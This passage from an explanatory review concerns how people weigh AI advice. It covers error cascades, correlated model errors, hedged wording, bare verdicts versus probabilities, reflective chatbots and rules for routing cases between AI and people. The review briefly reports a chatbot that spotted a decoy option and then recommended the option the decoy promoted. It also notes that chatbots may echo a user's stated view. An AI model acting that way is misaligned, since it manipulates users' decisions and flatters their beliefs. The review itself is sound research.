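As in the age-guessing experiment, agreement with the AI had little effect. People whose first verdict matched the AI's were no more likely to keep it, and no more confident in it, than people who saw no AI answer. People who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch, even when most earlier verdicts supported them.

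Neither right nor wrong labels significantly affected how likely people said they were to share real or fake news. A label can therefore spread a wrong belief through a chain of verdicts without spreading the story more widely.

These data are a limited test of the cascade model. The stories covered a single topic, the chains were short, and private impressions contained almost no information for a cascade to suppress. The impressions also weren't independent. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% on one story to 100% on another, and about a third of the chains went against the AI whether or not it was right. Some stories probably gave most readers the same impression, just as some quiz questions misled most students. Lu and colleagues accept that their model leaves this out and call for experiments that vary the accuracy of both the AI and the people.

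### Simulated remedies

Lu and colleagues also simulated ways to keep private evidence in the record, using chains of 60 people whose impressions are right 70% of the time. The more reliable way was to give each person an answer from a different AI, with independent errors. When people trusted an AI that is right 85% of the time too much, a group that shared a single answer never corrected a mistake. With separate answers, the group corrected 97% of the mistakes it would have kept with the shared AI, and it kept every right answer.

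Overweighting helps in this case because users who trust their own AI answer more than the record post that answer, and each post adds new evidence. Calibrated users start following the record sooner, and the resulting cascade stops their posts from adding new evidence. In a mixed crowd, where 60% of users underweight the AI and 40% overweight it, separate AI answers raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99% with a strong AI and from 77% to 88% with one that is right 60% of the time.

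The simulation assumes independent AIs, which platforms can't easily supply because different models make many of the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.39. If AIs that were each right 85% of the time had the same correlation, and on each question either all gave the same answer or erred independently, they would all be wrong together on about 6% of questions. A crowd that trusted them too much could then be right on at most about 94% of questions.

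The other remedy is to send a story to an expert when it takes many users to settle on a verdict. Below the threshold, users contradict a wrong label more often, so a slow chain is a weak sign that the AI may be wrong. When users' own impressions are right 70% of the time, the first person to follow the record regardless of their own view is on average number 2.6 in the chain if the label is right and number 3.2 if it is wrong. Without review, the simulated groups kept 89% of the right labels and corrected 62% of the wrong ones. With a suitable cut-off and an expert who is never wrong, they kept every right label and corrected about 70% of the wrong ones.

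A rule that calls in an expert when a chain is slow to agree fails where people most need it, because users who overweight the AI agree at once. In the mixed crowd with the strong AI, the rule triggered a review in only 13% of chains, and the group corrected 31% of the AI's mistakes, up from 19%.

Showing the AI's label later doesn't restore the lost evidence. A cascade may already have formed without the AI, and a strong label then redirects everyone who comes after it. If the label appears after the halfway point, most of the recorded verdicts still come from the earlier cascade, so the displayed majority can be the opposite of what current users are posting.

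### Forecasting crowds after ChatGPT

Outside the laboratory, people can ask a model without telling anyone, so researchers have to look for traces of the model's mistakes in what those people publish. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) did this with Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events into a community prediction. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 already resolved yes/no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen, since anyone who sensibly gives an unlikely event a 10% chance will be far off when it happens.

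Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 to test whether people had absorbed the models' errors. Community predictions moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, which the models partly anticipated. After Spiro accounted for the outcomes, a gap of 10 percentage points between the model and the community was associated with a shift of 0.2 points towards the model (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7), so the data are compatible with no influence.

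This is weak evidence that models don't affect such crowds. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared the last prediction before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT launched, when few forecasters can have made it part of their routine. The three models came out even later. Metaculus combines forecasts using a weighted median, which would hardly move if a minority of people copied a model.

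The forecasters also had good reason to ignore the models. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the community scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. Such a model could still cross the threshold for a forecaster who is less accurate than the community, but that forecaster would do better to follow the community prediction shown on the site.

Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar across five topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying the models, but with only five topics the change could easily be chance. Spiro attributes the early similarity to models learning human biases from their training data. If so, a model and a crowd can make the same error without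 either getting it from the other, and researchers who find a shared error can't assume that the model spread it.

### When to expect an error cascade

In a chain of the kind Lu and colleagues describe, a wrong AI answer locks in only if several conditions hold at once. The same answer, or near-copies of it, must reach most people in the chain. They must give it at least as much weight as their own evidence, or the first few must happen to agree with it. Later people must see only earlier verdicts, without the confidence behind them. If the first user in the example above had posted "63% sure it's real" instead of "real", the second could have worked out that the first user's own impression was "fake". There must also be few people who have much better evidence of their own, or who are willing to go against the earlier verdicts when their evidence contradicts them.

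The average participant in the news experiment didn't meet the second condition. People may meet it more easily on questions they have no view on, such as the film details in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues. Chains of AI agents are also likely to meet it, since the models Hashemi and colleagues tested followed earlier choices much more closely than people do.

The harm a cascade does depends on how accurate the suppressed judgments would have been when combined. If people are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, so five people who all follow an AI that is right 80% of the time are right less often than if they had voted independently. At the 51.5% accuracy of the news experiment, it would take about 500 independent people for the majority to match an AI that is right 75% of the time.

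## Ways to correct the weight people give

People can misjudge how accurate a model is, give its answer too much or too little weight even when they know its accuracy, or overlook that the answer is partly based on evidence they already have. A measure that corrects one of these errors may not correct the others. For example, telling people the AI's accuracy made no clear difference in the age-guessing experiment.

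### Showing people which answers to doubt

A published accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are weak, even to a person who believes it. A model can help by declining to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose again that a model is right 95% of the time on two thirds of questions and guesses on the rest. If it declines to answer the rest, a person who can't tell the two kinds of question apart can do as well as one who can. In the earlier example, that meant 87 right answers out of 100, compared with 80 from always following the model.

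Uncertain wording is a milder version of the same idea, and it helps only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Its hedged answers are right 57% of the time and its unhedged answers 89% of the time, so someone who is 70% sure of the opposite answer should follow only the unhedged ones. If the model hedged equally often on right and wrong answers, both kinds would be right 80% of the time, and anyone who trusted the hedged answers less would lose accuracy.

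In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy appeared to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people respond to a model's wording, so the harder problem is making the wording match the model's accuracy.

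Both OpenAI and Anthropic state this as a goal. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public rules for its models on 29 October 2026. Under these rules, models should be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should raise consequences that a user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

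In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to express neither more nor less confidence than they have, to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One of its reasons is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

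Even if a model followed the rules on confidence perfectly, its users could still make mistakes, because they have to combine its stated confidence with their own.

### When people trust their own evidence too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied people who knew how much to trust the AI. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. Before each judgment, they saw a probability from GPT-4o that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. They explained this in the instructions and used a quiz to check that participants had understood it.

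They still made too little use of the AI, mostly because they trusted their own evidence too much. In the quasi-Bayesian rule, the estimated exponent was 0.8 on the AI's probability and 1.6 on the participant's own evidence. Suppose half of all statements are true. A participant's search justifies 70% confidence that a particular statement is true, while the AI gives it a 25% chance. The table shows the participant's final confidence.

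| Exponents used | Belief that the statement is true | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 44% | false |
| Both as estimated | 62% | true |
| Weight on the AI corrected | 56% | true |
| Weight on own evidence corrected | 49% | false |

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculate that correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for perfect updating. Correcting their view of the AI would have added only 0.1. The researchers did not plan this calculation in advance, and it assumes that everyone updates in the same way. But it suggests that information about an AI may sometimes fail to improve decisions because people misjudge themselves rather than the AI.

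The radiologists had the opposite problem: they gave their own odds close to the right weight but gave the AI's evidence far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments also differed in task and method.

Participants saw the correct answer after every statement, but this feedback hardly changed how well they used the AI. They were also overconfident. When they reported being certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time.

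### Why a bare verdict can work better than a probability

A Bayesian would never do worse with a probability than with a "yes" or "no", because the probability contains more information, but people who update badly sometimes do. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) explains why, using the example of a loan officer who has to decide whether an applicant will repay.

Suppose half of all applicants repay. From reading the file, the officer gives this applicant a 30% chance, and the AI gives 60%. The AI used everything in the file, so the officer's reading adds nothing and the right decision is to approve the loan. An officer who wrongly treats the two estimates as independent multiplies odds of 0.43 by 1.5, arrives at 39%, and refuses. Now suppose the AI reports only that its figure is above 50%, and 80% of such applicants repay. The same officer multiplies 0.43 by 4, arrives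 at 63%, and approves. The yes/no answer offsets the officer's mistake here because it groups a weak case with stronger ones.

Grouping can also make decisions worse. If the officer's own estimate is 10% and the AI's is 95%, seeing the exact figure would raise the officer's estimate to 68% and lead to a correct approval. A bare "yes" would raise it only to 31%. Whether a verdict helps therefore depends on how many cases grouping improves and how many it worsens.

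Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists, who had worked in the field for 12 years on average. Each judged ten applications, simplified from real ones, under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents per correct decision.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
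| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Only the 50% cut-off clearly helped. This is where someone who knew only the AI's probability would change their decision. The advantage of a verdict based on this cut-off over the probability was not measured very precisely. It shrank from 4 points to 3, with a standard error of 1.4 points, after the researchers adjusted for which applications people had seen. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with that verdict than with the probability.

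The specialists would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed the AI, so the verdict worked by leading them to defer more. When people have evidence that the AI lacks, they need to know how strong the AI's evidence is to judge when to overrule it. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could search the web and the AI could not, a version limited to three probabilities did about as well as one with exact probabilities (72.5% against 72.3%). That experiment did not test a two-way verdict.

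Many of the specialists didn't want the exact figure either. Given a choice at the end, 69 chose the probability, 45 chose a yes/no verdict and 35 chose no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong also found large differences between specialists. They predict that using past decisions to choose the best cut-off for each person would add 2.5 points on average, but they had not yet tested this on new decisions.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

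Another approach is to keep people from accepting the AI's suggestion right away. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a nutrition task. Some had to request the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or commit to an answer before seeing it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were just shown a suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who already enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

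A chatbot can go further and withhold its answer. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), which analyses 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some had no AI, and others had a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two of the chatbot groups, people had to send at least one message per question. One of these groups had a chatbot that gave ordinary advice, and the other had one instructed to prompt reflection without giving answers.

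In one question, a club had booked a hotel room for a meeting and was then offered a better room for free. The money already spent should not have mattered. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel if the non-refundable payment was large rather than small. Ordinary advice reduced this difference to 16 points, but the reflective chatbot did not reduce it significantly. In another question, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes and been unlucky. The bad luck made people without AI 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time, and people with ordinary advice 10 points more likely. The effect was significantly smaller with ordinary advice than with the reflective chatbot.

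So withholding good advice had a drawback, but the ordinary chatbot's advice wasn't always good. On a question about magazine subscriptions, it made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option included only to make another look attractive. The chatbot correctly identified the decoy, then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

The reflective chatbot did better on moral dilemmas. People first judged whether someone may divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, and then whether someone may push a man in front of a train to save five. Their two answers were more consistent after they talked to the reflective chatbot. More consistent answers aren't necessarily more correct, though, since some moral theories treat the two cases differently.

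Neither chatbot had a detectable effect on how people later answered similar questions without AI. Dropout makes the groups hard to compare, because 94% of people without AI finished the survey but only 65% of those assigned the reflective chatbot did. Those who stayed in the reflective chatbot group may have been more patient or more interested in AI.

### Keeping the person's evidence separate

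Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer may also help them avoid counting that answer twice. Someone with no view might see a "yes" from an 80% accurate model, reread the question with that answer in mind, and think their own impression also favours "yes". If they treat that impression as independent and equally reliable, they will be 94% sure instead of 80%. If they had recorded their view beforehand, they could see that they had started at 50%.

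The trials give limited support for having people form their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's output first, and whether they had to state a belief before seeing the second. Neither made a systematic difference to decisions or final beliefs. But the AI's output came first in only about 10% of cases, and specialists weren't asked for the earlier belief in only about 10%, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Lu and colleagues also found no clear effect of timing on accuracy in their news experiment. Committing to an answer may make people reluctant to change it, which would offset some of the benefit of judging first.

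With a chatbot, stating a view first creates another problem, because the model may repeat it. Its agreement is then much weaker evidence. People can avoid both problems by recording their view where the model can't see it and then asking a neutral question. They could write "55% yes" on paper, for example, and ask "Is this true?" instead of "This is true, isn't it?"

Keeping that record in an earlier conversation with the same chatbot is risky, because it could still affect the chatbot's later answers. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new rules include guidance on using past conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants.

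No trial seems to have compared hiding a person's record from the chatbot with letting the chatbot read it. But in many experiments on AI advice, the AI could not see what people had reported, and people still gave its answers the wrong weight. Hiding the record can keep the chatbot from echoing it, but it can't make people combine two separate pieces of evidence correctly.

It also can't show that both pieces of evidence have the same source unless the model's output includes the evidence behind its answer. If that evidence is a shadow the radiologist has already counted, the radiologist can see that the AI's "yes" adds nothing. Mercier and Morin found that people handle concrete signs of dependence better than statistical ones, which suggests that listing the evidence would work better than publishing a correlation. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and explanations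 can make a wrong answer more convincing. For groups, giving people answers from different AIs or sending some cases to an expert addresses the same error without requiring anyone to notice the overlap.

### Choosing who decides each case

If people combine evidence badly, an organisation can stop asking them to do it in the cases where it goes worst. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky give a rule for choosing these cases. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see that probability. An AI acting alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best attainable accuracy from this choice is therefore the average, over all statements, of

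max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

For a Bayesian with correct beliefs, V(x) would be at least as large as the other two, because such a person could always copy the AI. So handing cases to the AI would never improve on assistance. It can with real people, because they sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

The researchers estimated V from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from the AI alone. People were more accurate than the AI whenever its probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. For example, on the statements that the AI rated as probably false, people who saw its rating were right 73% of the time, but would have been right about 76% of the time if they had copied it.

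Under the resulting policy, the AI decides when its probability is below 33% or above 69%. Otherwise, a person who sees the AI's probability decides. The researchers tested the policy on a new group of 2,000 people. They also used V to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with web search access.

| Who decides | GPT-4o, tested | GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted |
|---|---|---|
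| A person without AI | 68.9% | – |
| An assisted person, every time | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| The AI, every time | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI or an assisted person, case by case | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With GPT-4o, the case-by-case policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI assistance on every case. Hiding the AI's probability from the people who judged the uncertain cases barely reduced accuracy, which was 74.7%. Nearly all of the benefit came from assigning each case to the right decision-maker, and very little came from people and AI working on the same case. If software had combined each person's stated probability with the AI's, accuracy would have been about 75.3%, only slightly higher.

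The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption fails if the AI's evidence largely repeats their own, as Dreyfuss and Hoong point out about their loan experiment. The overlap was small in the fact-checking data. Unassisted people did about 2 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. But the predictions for the policies that used automation were accurate to within half a point.

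The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol involve no new human participants and assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. People would still decide 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5%, but would add only 0.3 points to what the AI achieves alone. Even that gain may be overstated, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

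Letting an AI decide is often not an option. US mortgage lenders, for example, remain liable for loans that an automated system has recommended, so they keep people in charge of the final decision. In the fact-checking experiment, when a person always had to decide, showing them the AI's probability was clearly better than withholding it, by 3.4 points. There may also be harms that would not show up in an hour-long trial. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* cites research in which people who rely too much on AI learn less about the subject over time, which would matter if they later had to judge the hard cases.

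### The risk of making people too sceptical

One objection to measures against overreliance is that people already underuse accurate models, and warnings and delays will make this worse. The arithmetic supports the objection for any measure that reduces reliance indiscriminately. If a measure makes someone who is right 70% of the time reject, at random, the answers of an independent model that is right 80% of the time, that person misses about 1.7 corrections for each mistake the measure prevents. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person misses about 8.

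In the fact-checking and loan experiments, underuse of the AI's advice was the larger problem. In both, assisted people were less accurate than the AI alone, and the intervention that helped loan specialists most made them follow the AI more. The Behavioural Insights Team's reflective chatbot shows the risk of underuse most directly, since people who received it kept more of the errors that plain advice would have corrected.

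The results differ when the AI is usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more cautious with the film chatbot, and they got more questions right. People also accepted fewer wrong answers in the trials by Buçinca and colleagues and by Kim, Liao and colleagues, and overall accuracy rose in the latter. A study that reports only how many wrong answers people rejected can't show whether they judged the answers better or just trusted the AI less. Researchers also have to count the right answers people rejected, and weight the two counts by how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.
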